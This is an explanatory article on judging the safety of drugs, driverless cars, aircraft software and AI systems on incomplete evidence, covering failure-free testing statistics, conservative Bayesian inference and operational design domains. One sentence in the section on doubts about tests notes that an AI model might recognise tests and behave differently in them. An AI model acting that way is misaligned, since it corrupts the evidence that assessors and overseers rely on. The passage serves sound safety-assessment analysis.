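# Assessing the Safety of Technologies That Cannot Be Tested in Every Context

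## Why technologies are approved before their safety is known everywhere

Safety assessment means deciding whether a technology is safe enough to use. For a medicine, a driverless car, a nuclear reactor or an artificial intelligence (AI) system, someone has to decide before it has been used in every situation it will face. Some patients will differ from those in the trials, some roads will be new to the test cars, and some users will give an AI system tasks that its developer never considered. Because some of what testing misses can be learned only through use, regulators and developers routinely approve technologies on incomplete evidence.

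### Basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who write safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. An open trench in a road is a hazard at any hour, but the risk is higher at night, when drivers have less chance of avoiding it. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, and tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. The guide warns against taking "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, because some risk remains in every product after its makers have reduced what they can.

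The context of use consists of the users, the task, the setting and the surrounding conditions. The same product can be tolerably safe in one context and dangerous in another. For instance, an employer can train workers and make them wear protective equipment, but a manufacturer cannot require this of people at home. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, identifies five layers of context for an AI system: other software, hardware, the physical environment, the people who work with the system, and the social and political setting. A hospital that is short of staff may rely on a diagnostic tool more than its designers intended, which makes patients less safe even though the software is the same.

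Residual uncertainty is what assessors still do not know about a technology's safety when they decide about it. It differs from the risk that remains after precautions, which may be well measured, such as a one-in-a-million chance of death. Assessors face uncertainty when they do not know whether that chance is one in a million or one in a thousand. In *Closing the gaps*, a study of automated driving, Burton and McDermid (2023) distinguish degrees of uncertainty. Assessors can sometimes attach probabilities to what they do not know. In other cases they can only describe plausible situations, without statistics. At worst, they are unaware that anything is missing.

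The ISO/IEC procedure for reducing risk requires assessors to identify a product's likely users, its intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. They then identify the hazards at each stage of the product's life and reduce each risk until it is tolerable. The procedure is sound for the risks they identify. For the technologies considered here, however, the lists of users, uses and hazards are never complete, or the risk estimates are guesses, for several reasons.

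### Why safety cannot be shown everywhere

A serious failure may be too rare to observe before approval. Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine (Janssen) rarely caused a dangerous combination of blood clots and low platelet counts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had confirmed 60 cases, nine of them fatal, among reports received by March 2022, a rate of 3.23 cases per million doses. At that rate, a trial that vaccinated 20,000 people would have about a 6% chance of including even one case. Raising that chance to 95% would require vaccinating roughly 930,000 people, and one case would not establish the cause. Early use revealed the problem but underestimated its rate. According to Healio's *FDA restricts use of Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine* (2022), US health agencies paused the rollout over six cases in the first 6.8 million doses, which is a little over a quarter of the later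 rate.

Other failures happen readily in the right circumstances, but there are too many circumstances to test. A road scene with only ten features, each with ten possible values, would have ten billion combinations. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026. The cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Lane closures and traffic officers are ordinary parts of driving, but a developer cannot list in advance every arrangement of cones, signs and gestures that might defeat the software. Engineers call a situation that exposes such a weakness a "triggering condition". Under ISO 21448, the relevant car-safety standard, developers should find as many of these conditions as they can and argue that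 few remain. Burton and McDermid point out that the standard gives no guidance on how few is acceptable, and that in complex systems some unknown conditions will always remain.

Evidence also goes out of date, because the technology or its contexts change after approval. In late 2025 Waymo issued a software fix for taxis that had driven past stopped school buses. A year later the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* relays the agency's statement that most of the reported incidents came after the fix. That count does not by itself prove that the fix failed, since Waymo was expanding and the period after the fix was long, but it does mean that the new software needed to be checked again. Approval can also change the contexts in which a technology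 is used. Drug trials often exclude patients over 60 and those with other illnesses, and The Medicine Maker's *Adapting to the Future of Licensing* describes how a drug then enters routine use by thousands of patients after authorisation, possibly including unapproved uses.

These gaps need different remedies. A larger trial helps find rare failures but adds little if all its participants are similar. More varied testing helps with unfamiliar contexts. Neither covers changes made after testing, so someone has to keep checking.

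### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for better evidence has its own drawback, and the best-known account of it comes from the British scholar David Collingridge in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that the effects exist or are coming, and they must still be able to change the technology. They seldom meet both conditions. Early on, they could change the technology but do not know enough about the harm to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

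Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today those effects are plain, but change is hard because so many other technologies depend on the car. Collingridge was concerned with social consequences, which are broader than the failures most safety regulators look for. The same difficulty applies to both, because wider use of a technology provides evidence about its effects while also increasing dependence on it.

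Collingridge thought some control was still possible, and advised preferring "corrigible" decisions, whose mistakes are found quickly and cost little to correct. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that following this advice still requires prediction. Monitoring and flexibility cost money, and nobody can judge how much to spend on them without some idea of the errors to come. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a programme to monitor air pollution. This is a good objection to Collingridge's claim that early decisions rest on ignorance. It is a weaker objection to the advice, because, as Croy also says, most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. People could foresee far more about the electric car in 1990 than about the petrol car in 1908.

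*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation since 1980, argues that the conflict between knowledge and control is real but does not make control impossible. New technologies often do harm through old mechanisms, such as exhaust gases and waste, which regulators already understand. Rare disasters in nuclear power and aviation are hard to predict, but they can still be controlled to some extent because fairly few, competent organisations run the equipment and engineers can build in several layers of protection. The article's assessment of nuclear safety relies heavily on death counts, and readers who give more weight to evacuated towns may find it too favourable. The article expects the most trouble from capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined.

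In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) trace the dilemma to assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act. Approval law mainly addresses the power to act. A regulator that can narrow or cancel a permit keeps some control after harm becomes visible, although this power gets harder to use as more people rely on the product.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related problem in AI, the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly and evidence about risks arrives slowly, so policymakers risk entrenching measures that do not work if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait.

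### Two kinds of error

A decision-maker can approve something dangerous or refuse something beneficial. The standard example of the first error is thalidomide, which European regulators allowed in the 1950s and which caused severe birth defects. The second error is harder to see, because patients who would have recovered on a drug they never received do not know it. *FDA's Dr. Nos*, an opinion piece from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, stresses that wrongful approvals are highly visible and draw criticism of the regulator. That gives officials a reason to be too cautious. Developers have the opposite incentive, because they earn nothing until the product is on sale.

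With a fixed body of evidence, a stricter standard lets fewer unsafe technologies through but also rejects more safe ones. More evidence can reduce both errors, but collecting it takes time, and people who need the technology now have to go without it in the meantime.

Having to choose between full approval and refusal makes the problem worse. Suppose assessors see a one-in-ten chance of a serious flaw in a device that a million people would use. If they approve it, they expose all of those people to that chance at once. If they refuse, there is a nine-in-ten chance that they are withholding a good device, and they also prevent the use that might have settled the question. If 10,000 people used the device under close observation, a hundredth as many people would be exposed, and the assessors would learn something if the flaw was common enough to appear in a group of that size.

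In *Adaptive licensing*, Eichler and colleagues (2012) similarly object that an experimental medicine is presumed to be fully vetted once it is licensed, though the evidence is the same as it was the day before. They favour learning in steps and acknowledging the uncertainty. Regulators already do some of this when they have to. They paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, resumed it after a couple of weeks, and restricted it in May 2022.

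In practice, then, a decision about an incompletely tested technology has several working parts:

- Evidence from tests, trials and early use shows how often failures occur, within limits that the RAND Corporation's mileage figures for driverless cars made well known.
- Limits on use confine approval to the contexts that the evidence covers.
- A structured argument connects the evidence to the claim of safety and states the assumptions in between.
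- A decision rule, of which the precautionary principle is one example, settles how much uncertainty is acceptable.
- Stages widen permission step by step as results come in.
- Conditions oblige the developer to supply missing evidence after approval.
- Monitoring finds failures in use and gives the regulator grounds to demand changes or withdraw permission.

### Who assesses, and who must prove what

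The developer usually produces most of the evidence, because it knows the product best and has access to it first. It also has the most to gain from a favourable answer. A regulator represents the public and decides how much risk is tolerable and whether the developer has met that standard. Independent assessors, such as test laboratories and outside auditors, check the developer's work for either party. Their independence depends on who pays them, how much they may see and whether they may publish their findings.

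Some schemes also divide the regulator's job. Burton and McDermid describe a British proposal for automated vehicles in which the manufacturer submits a safety case (a structured argument with supporting evidence) and one authority decides whether to approve the vehicle. A separate in-use regulator then compares accident data with a target. European rules, for example, mention a figure of one hazardous event in ten million hours. If a single manufacturer misses the target, the regulator works with that company. If every manufacturer misses it, the technical requirements are probably at fault, and the regulator revises them. The approving authority therefore does not have to prove a very low accident rate before any cars are in service, but regulators learn the true rate from cars already on public roads.

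The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for these technologies. US drug law places that burden on the company. The University of Akron's *The Tradeoffs Involved in New Drug Approval* (2020) explains that the FDA keeps a medicine off the market until the company proves it safe and effective through laboratory, animal and human studies. Under US federal law, car manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA generally steps in when it suspects a defect. The cars stay in use while it investigates.

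General-purpose AI models, which people can use for many tasks the developer never specified, mostly don't need legal approval before release. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that risk management for these models was still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legally required. Where no law requires approval, the developer decides when its own evidence of safety is good enough, and critics have to show that it isn't. Businesses that build products on these models are poorly placed to assess the risk themselves. Habli notes that they often lack the access to the model and its training data needed to estimate how likely harm is.

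## What testing and early use can show

The most direct evidence of safety is a record of how much a system has been used, in miles, flights or cases, and how often it has failed. The simplest record is what engineers call failure-free operation, a counted amount of use in which the failure of interest did not occur. A perfect system would produce such a record, but a dangerous one might too, if it was lucky or had not run for long. The assessor therefore has to work out how much failure-free use is enough to support a claim of safety.

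### Counting failure-free miles

Suppose a driverless car has the same small chance, F, of causing a death in every mile, and that one mile has no effect on the next. Its chance of completing a mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and its chance of completing n miles without one is Rⁿ. If Rⁿ is only 5%, then n clean miles would be a surprising result for such a car. An assessor who sees that result can reject the rate F, and anything worse, with 95% confidence. In general the confidence C is

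C = 1 − Rⁿ

and rearranging gives the number of failure-free miles needed:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 95% confidence and a small failure rate, the answer is close to 3 divided by F. To show that failures happen less than once in a million miles, a car needs about three million miles without one.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to the 2013 death rate on US roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death before testers could say with 95% confidence that the cars' death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

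The 95% means that a car with a worse death rate than human drivers would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. It is not the chance that the car is as safe as a human driver. That chance also depends on how likely the car was to be safe before testing, which the formula leaves out.

The 275 million miles is also a best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Once deaths occur, the assessor has to estimate a rate from them. At 95% confidence, the margin of error as a fraction of that rate is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. A 20% margin therefore requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Safer cars would take even longer, because they would have fewer deaths per mile.

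Less serious events happen more often, so it takes fewer miles to measure their rate. By the same formula, a car would need to drive only about four million miles without an injury to show that its injury rate is as low as the reported rate for human drivers. But Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported, so a test fleet that records every minor collision can look less safe than human drivers when it isn't.

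A larger fleet shortens the waiting times. Waymo's recall of November 2026 covered 4,488 cars, and that many cars on RAND's schedule would drive 275 million miles in a little over 100 days. But a company builds a fleet that large by carrying passengers, so the regulator gets most of this evidence after making its first decision.

### The limits found in 1993

Engineers had already met this problem in aircraft software. Civil aviation commonly requires that a system have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even this rate leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many such systems.

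Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take to produce one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

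Testing can take too long even when developers fix faults as they appear and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. As testers removed the first six bugs from one program, its failure probability fell from 98% to less than 0.1% per input. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 bugs were removed, but the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear.

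Testing and fixing software brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini show this effect in test data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, a possibility that most models for estimating reliability from such data ignore.

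Systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, if each test takes a tenth of a second. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so engineers cannot speed up its testing this way.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what failure-free operation shows about the future if the assessor knows nothing else about the system. Their answer was that a system that has survived r uses has only about an even chance of surviving r more. One way to see this is to treat every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. The chance of surviving r uses, averaged over all those possibilities, is 1/(r + 1), and the chance of surviving 2r is 1/(2r + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a system which has survived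 r uses will survive r more:

(r + 1) / (2r + 1)

For 1,000 uses this is 50.02%, and it approaches one half as r grows. An assessor relying on test results alone therefore needs a test record much longer than the future period they want to be confident about.

For design faults in aircraft, Western aviation authorities accept evidence that the developer followed demanding engineering practices, and do not ask for statistical proof. The UK's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good development and independent checks, including statistical testing. Both approaches rely on knowledge about the system from before it runs, and it remains an open question how far that knowledge can justify confidence in its safety.

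### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine earlier knowledge with test results. The assessor begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then uses Bayes' theorem to shift probability towards the rates that best explain the results. An engineer may have good grounds for saying "I am 90% confident that this system meets its target", but nobody has good grounds for assigning a probability to every possible rate. Assessors often choose a prior because it is mathematically convenient. This choice can determine the conclusion if the tests produce no failures, though it hardly matters if they produce many.

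Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the need for a complete curve. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to RAND's question about driverless cars, as follows:

1. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. In the main example, they are 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than the average human driver. They do not say how the other 10% is distributed.
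2. They consider every prior that fits those beliefs.
3. They find the prior that is least favourable to the claim they want to make, here that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. That prior puts 90% on a car exactly 100 times safer and 10% on a car very slightly worse than a human driver. A much worse car would be less of a problem, because testing would soon expose it.
4. They update this prior with the test results and report the confidence it gives. Any other prior that fits their beliefs would give at least as much.

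A 90% prior means odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The test therefore has to multiply the odds by about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds are 1 to 9 and the test has to multiply them by 171. This takes 476 million miles without a death, well above RAND's figure.

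The reduction in testing comes entirely from the prior belief, so the assessor must be able to justify that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that support for it could come from a separate safety system, such as one that stops the car. Such a system can be simple enough for engineers to verify by established methods, even though the main driving software relies on machine learning. Support could also come from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks.

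The conservative method requires many more miles once someone dies. To support a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, the classical calculation needs 243 million miles and the conservative one needs 3.9 billion. This is because the stated belief allows that good cars may be so safe that a death is extremely unlikely, in which case a single death is strong evidence of a bad car.

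The assessor's prior beliefs also limit what they can claim. If they believe only that the car is probably 100 times safer than a human driver, no amount of failure-free driving will support a claim that it is 1,000 times safer. They also cannot assume that the least favourable prior for one question is the least favourable for another. Zhao and colleagues show that a prior chosen to be pessimistic about whether the car meets a target can be too optimistic about its average failure rate.

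### Confidence bootstrapping

Even 69 million miles is a lot for a test fleet to drive. But a regulator deciding about the next few months may only need to know the chance of getting through them without an accident, rather than the failure rate over the product's whole life. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) addresses this narrower question with a method called "confidence bootstrapping", in which developers start on a small scale and each period of safe operation supports a longer or larger one.

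In a simple example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that a system has no dangerous fault and so will never fail in the way that concerns them. If it does have one, they do not know how often it would cause a failure. The system then completes r uses without failing.

Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived those r uses. The chance that a system of either kind survives them is 0.9 + 0.1x. To survive those and k times as many again, a faulty system needs to be lucky for longer, so the chance is 0.9 + 0.1x^(1+k). The chance of surviving the further uses, given that the system has survived the first r, is therefore

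(0.9 + 0.1x^(1+k)) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

The assessor does not know x, so they use the value that gives the lowest result. For r more uses, that value is about 0.49, which corresponds to a faulty system with a roughly even chance of surviving the test. A fault that caused failures much more often would probably have shown up in the test, and with one that caused them much less often, the system would probably survive the next r uses as well. The table gives the results for longer stretches of use.

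| Further uses | Lowest chance of no failure | Highest chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| r | 97.4% | 2.6% |
| 2r | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| 5r | 94.0% | 6.0% |
| 10r | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| 100r | 90.5% | 9.5% |

The probability in the first row is much higher than the 50% given by the test record alone. For longer periods it falls towards 90%, the assessor's estimate before the test. A decision to allow 100 times as much use depends almost entirely on that original estimate, because the test adds only half a percentage point.

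This is why the steps should be small. If the first failure comes early, it exposes few people, as with the device tried on 10,000 users before a million. Small steps also let the regulator decide each time whether the next increase in risk is acceptable. They do not make the system safer, and the chance of a failure during the next 10r uses is still up to 7.3%.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that commercial aviation already works roughly like this. An aircraft type might make 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by the time they wrote. The test flights can support a prediction about the first six months of service, when only a few aircraft are flying, but not about 62 million flights. Experience from those six months then supports a prediction about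 the next six, when the fleet is larger.

This confidence covers a much shorter period when the fleet is growing. Suppose a safe record supports five times as much further use as it contains. If the number of vehicles stays the same, one safe year supports five more. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate from the start, total use grows with the square of time, and one safe year supports only about another year and a half. Bishop and colleagues describe five vehicles that run for two years on a restricted site before production begins at ten a month. The period for which the operator has 95% confidence of no accident then drops to ten months. Starting production at three a month and increasing it to ten a month after a year keeps that period above 15 months.

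The method works best on restricted sites. An automated truck in a mine does a limited job in a controlled place, and its safety system may be simple enough for engineers to be confident that it has no dangerous fault. For a car that has to cope with all public roads, the assessor can claim only that the failure rate is probably very low, which is close enough to zero for a short trial. In one example, an assessor is 80% confident that a car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and requires a 90% chance of no accident during the trial. One safe month with one car then supports a month with three. After a safe month with nine cars, the record supports about four more months with nine. The approximation holds for roughly the first million kilometres.

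In the simple version of the safety argument, a single accident invalidates the argument because it disproves the belief that the system had no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when an accident would be an alarming sign. It is no longer reasonable for a large fleet, where some crashes are expected even if the cars are acceptably safe. Once there have been enough crashes, ordinary statistical methods can be used instead. Their method does not cover the period in between, when there have been too few crashes to use ordinary statistics.

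The method also requires the system and its surroundings to stay the same, or at least not to get worse. But developers of driverless cars update their software often and move into new cities.

### Carrying evidence to a new context

A system's failure rate depends on the context in which it is used. Two contexts can contain the same situations and still produce different rates, because dangerous situations are more frequent in one of them. When a system moves to a new context, assessors can count all the old evidence or discard it and start again. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use the old evidence without counting it in full, if they can say how confident they are that the new context is no more dangerous than the old one.

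Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, which is just enough for 95% confidence that it matches human drivers there. The company wants to make the same claim about City B. If the assessor is certain that City B is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no new driving there. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs 19 million miles in City B without a death, and if the assessor is 80% confident, it needs about 170 million.

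The last figure is, surprisingly, higher than the 69 million miles that City A required, because the assessor starts with weaker evidence for City B. They had direct grounds for 90% confidence in the car in City A, but for City B they have only a comparison with City A, and they have 20% doubt about that comparison. A very long clean record in City A can even weaken the case for City B, since it may mean that City A is unusually easy.

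Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, give the assessor direct grounds for confidence in both contexts. In their example, a car has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. They count scenarios, meaning short sequences of traffic events, and they conclude that 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the winter replace about 120 from the summer. The result depends on these assumptions:

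- The car and its software do not change, and it has had no failures in either season.
- The assessor is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000.
- They are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving, which supports this belief but does not prove it.
- The claim they want to make is fairly modest: no more than one failure in 1,000 summer scenarios.

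The paper leaves out its proof, and a direct calculation from the same assumptions, with 200 summer scenarios already completed, gives a figure closer to 160. By either figure, old evidence is worth roughly an eighth to a sixth as much as new evidence in this example. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving adds little, because the remaining doubt is about whether winter is a fair guide to summer. The example also runs from a harder season to an easier one, so a developer with a clean summer record could not use it to justify skipping tests in snow.

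### Doubts about the tests

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent of one another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider the case where the assessor is not quite sure of this. In their model, a failure on one test can make failure on the next more likely, and likewise for successes. In the extreme case, the tests are so alike that a system passes all of them or fails all of them. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses would then have a 99.99% chance of passing the whole series, whether it took ten tests or ten million.

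Even a small doubt matters. If the assessor starts with a 5% probability that outcomes are linked in this way, their confidence rises at first as clean tests accumulate, then levels off, and eventually falls towards zero. Confidence eventually falls because, after an extremely long run of successes, "the tests are all easy in the same way" becomes a better explanation than "the system is merely good enough". A general-purpose AI model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them would be an extreme case of such linked outcomes.

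This is a worst-case result, and it does not mean that assessors should stop testing early. In Salako and Zhao's examples, the cautious figure stays close to the ordinary one for some time, particularly when prior confidence is high. But assessors should put some of their effort into varying the tests, because a single test car that covers the same roads every day can accumulate many very similar miles.

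### Doubts about the records

The assessor also needs a reliable count of failures. If a log records only half of them, then 275 million miles with no recorded death supports a rate of 2.18 per 100 million miles, twice the one claimed. Deaths are rarely missed, but smaller failures can be. If a safety monitor brakes too late and the other driver swerves in time, the failure may not be recorded. When a monitor brakes, somebody has to judge whether a crash would otherwise have followed, usually by reconstructing the scene in simulation.

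Failing to record how a system failed can be as serious as failing to record the failure at all. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can fail by intervening when it should not, or by failing to intervene when it should. Some logs record that the monitor failed but not which type of failure occurred. This omission doesn't affect the calculation if there have been no failures, but it can make an enormous difference after even one.

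In their example, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who does not know what kind of mistake it was calculates that about ten billion more correct decisions would restore their earlier confidence, while one who knows the kind and takes it into account needs about ten trillion. Under slightly weaker prior beliefs, no number is enough. If a good monitor might never make that kind of mistake, making it once is strong evidence that this monitor is not good. No developer could test anywhere near this many decisions, but the example shows that an assessor with poor records can follow a cautious method correctly and still be too optimistic.

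### Doubts about the prior

The most serious weakness is that the prior confidence may be misplaced. Experienced organisations have been badly wrong about systems they had checked at great expense. Bishop and colleagues write that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

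Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows what this does to the risk of flying in a new type of aircraft. Suppose that 90% of newly certified types are as safe as claimed, with no more than one accident in ten million flights, and that the other 10% are much worse, with one accident in every 100 flights. A passenger who knows only that the aircraft is newly certified faces a risk of

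0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000. That is 10,000 times the certified figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the certificate is wrong. The percentages are invented for illustration, and real airliners have a far better record than this. The structure of the sum is what matters. If engineers improved the claim from one accident in ten million flights to one in ten billion, the passenger's risk would hardly change.

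Making the main claim less likely to be false would reduce the passenger's risk. So would limiting the danger if the claim is false, and for this Strigini recommends backup claims. For example, an assessor might be able to say that even if the main argument fails, separate evidence shows no more than one accident in 10,000 flights. If that evidence is sound, the passenger's risk drops to about one in 100,000. Regulators often ask for such evidence, even though it would be redundant if the main claim were certain.

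Accident-free use also builds confidence in a system's safety, but slowly. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a system whose developers are 80% confident that it fails no more than once in 100,000 uses. A cautious assessor would need to see about 1,000 uses without an accident before putting the risk of an accident on the next use at one in 10,000, which is still ten times the developers' claimed maximum.

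The same doubt affects confidence bootstrapping. If the assessor's 90% confidence that the system has no dangerous fault should have been 70%, the highest possible chance of a failure in the next r uses rises from 2.6% to 8.9%. For the next 10r uses, it rises from 7.3% to 23%. Increasing use in small steps therefore limits the damage from an overconfident assessor as well as from a faulty system.

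Better priors would need better records of how past assessments turned out. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems meeting a given standard they would expect ever to fail, and comparing the answers with how many such systems have failed in service. However, experts may guess badly, and a system with no recorded failures may still contain a fault. Strigini and colleagues are also analysing airworthiness directives, the orders that regulators issue when they find an unsafe condition in an aircraft they have already certified.

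## Limiting approval to stated conditions of use

A developer who cannot show that a technology is safe everywhere can try to show that it is safe under stated conditions. For example, the test record may be too short and the prior confidence too weak to approve a driverless car for all roads, but both may be sufficient for dry motorways at low speed. The regulator then approves only that use. Automated-vehicle engineers call the stated conditions the operational design domain, which covers the places, weather, speeds, users and other circumstances for which they designed the system.

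A smaller claim is easier to support because there is less to test, and because the developer can choose conditions in which failures are rarer or do less harm. A car on a motorway meets no crossroads and very few pedestrians. But someone now has to keep the technology inside its limits. If q is the share of use that takes place outside them, the overall accident rate is

(1 − q) × rate inside + q × rate outside

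Suppose a technology causes accidents at 100 times the rate when it is used outside its approved conditions. If only 1% of use is outside those conditions, the overall accident rate is about twice the rate within them, and that 1% of use accounts for about half of all accidents.

### Setting the limits

Developers usually work through five steps:

1. They list the conditions that affect risk. For a vehicle these include the type of road, the weather, the light, the speed, the other traffic and the state of the driver.
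2. They set a limit on each condition that somebody can check. "Good weather" is too vague, but "the sensors can see at least 150 metres ahead" will do. Many limits depend on each other, since a speed that is safe on a dry road may be too fast in rain.
3. They test inside the limits and at their edges. Nuclear engineers look in particular for "cliff edges", where a small change in conditions makes the outcome much worse. A limit should stop well short of one.
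4. They give the system, or the people running it, a way to detect that it is about to leave its limits.
5. They define what happens then. The system can stop, hand over to a person, or degrade, which means carrying on with reduced functions, such as a lower speed.

Every one of these responses takes time, so the system has to detect the coming change early enough to complete the response.

### Automated lane keeping on motorways

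The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies all five steps to cars that steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on motorways. The driver does not have to watch the road but must be ready to take over. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, an online history of the regulation, shows that the original version took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h. A second version, in force since January 2023, raised the limit to 130 km/h and remains the basis of the rules, with later supplements. Its main limits are:

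| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Road | Closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic |
| Speed | At most 130 km/h; above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes by itself during an automatic stop |
| Forward sensing range | At least 46 metres for speeds up to 60 km/h, rising to 150 metres for 130 km/h |
| Weather and visibility | No fixed figure; the manufacturer explains how the car detects poor conditions and responds |
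| Driver | In the seat, belted, and showing at least two signs of being available, such as blinking or head movement, in the last 30 seconds |
| Equipment | No fault that affects safe operation, a successful self-check and a working data recorder |

The sensing range the table requires at each speed gives the car enough distance to react and stop. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the value the regulation assumes, needs about 130 metres to stop from 130 km/h. A range of 150 metres leaves it 20 metres, or about half a second, to react. If fog cuts the range to 75 metres, the table allows only 90 km/h, and the car has to slow down.

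To get approval, the manufacturer demonstrates the system to a test laboratory, on a track and on public roads. The laboratory checks, for example, that the sensors detect other road users at the declared range. For conditions these tests don't cover, it examines the manufacturer's own safety analysis.

The driver can switch the system on only when all the conditions hold. If one stops holding, the car normally issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. For a planned event, such as the driver's exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver does nothing. For roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must come as soon as the car detects the problem. The car keeps driving in the meantime, and its warnings grow stronger within four seconds. If the driver has not responded, the car may begin to stop after at least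 ten seconds, or immediately if it has a severe fault. It brakes fairly gently and stops in its lane or, if it can reach one, in a safer place such as the hard shoulder. The driver must then restart the engine before using the system again.

British officials have questioned whether ten seconds is long enough for a driver to take over safely. A sudden hazard leaves even less time. At 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, more than twice the required sensing range, and it reaches an object first seen at 150 metres in about four seconds. A handover is therefore too slow to prevent a collision with a stationary lorry, and the regulation requires the car to stop behind one by itself at any permitted operating speed.

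Some collisions remain outside the claim. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid hitting it only if the time left before impact, in seconds, is more than

relative speed / 12 + 0.35

with the speed in metres per second. For a vehicle travelling 36 km/h slower, that is about 1.2 seconds. The other vehicle must also have been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. With less warning than this, the car must still try to reduce the danger, but the regulation accepts that it may not succeed.

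Checks on the driver take longer. A driver could fall asleep just after the system has confirmed that they are available. At the slowest timings the regulation permits, 30 seconds would then pass before a warning, another 15 before the transition demand, and at least ten more before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about two kilometres in that time. This delay is tolerable only because the car is still driving itself, and only if no other limit fails in the same minute.

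The data recorder logs every transition demand with its time, its cause and the software version. Regulators could use these logs to count how often cars reach their limits. But the required entries contain no sensor data, so they cannot show what the car failed to detect.

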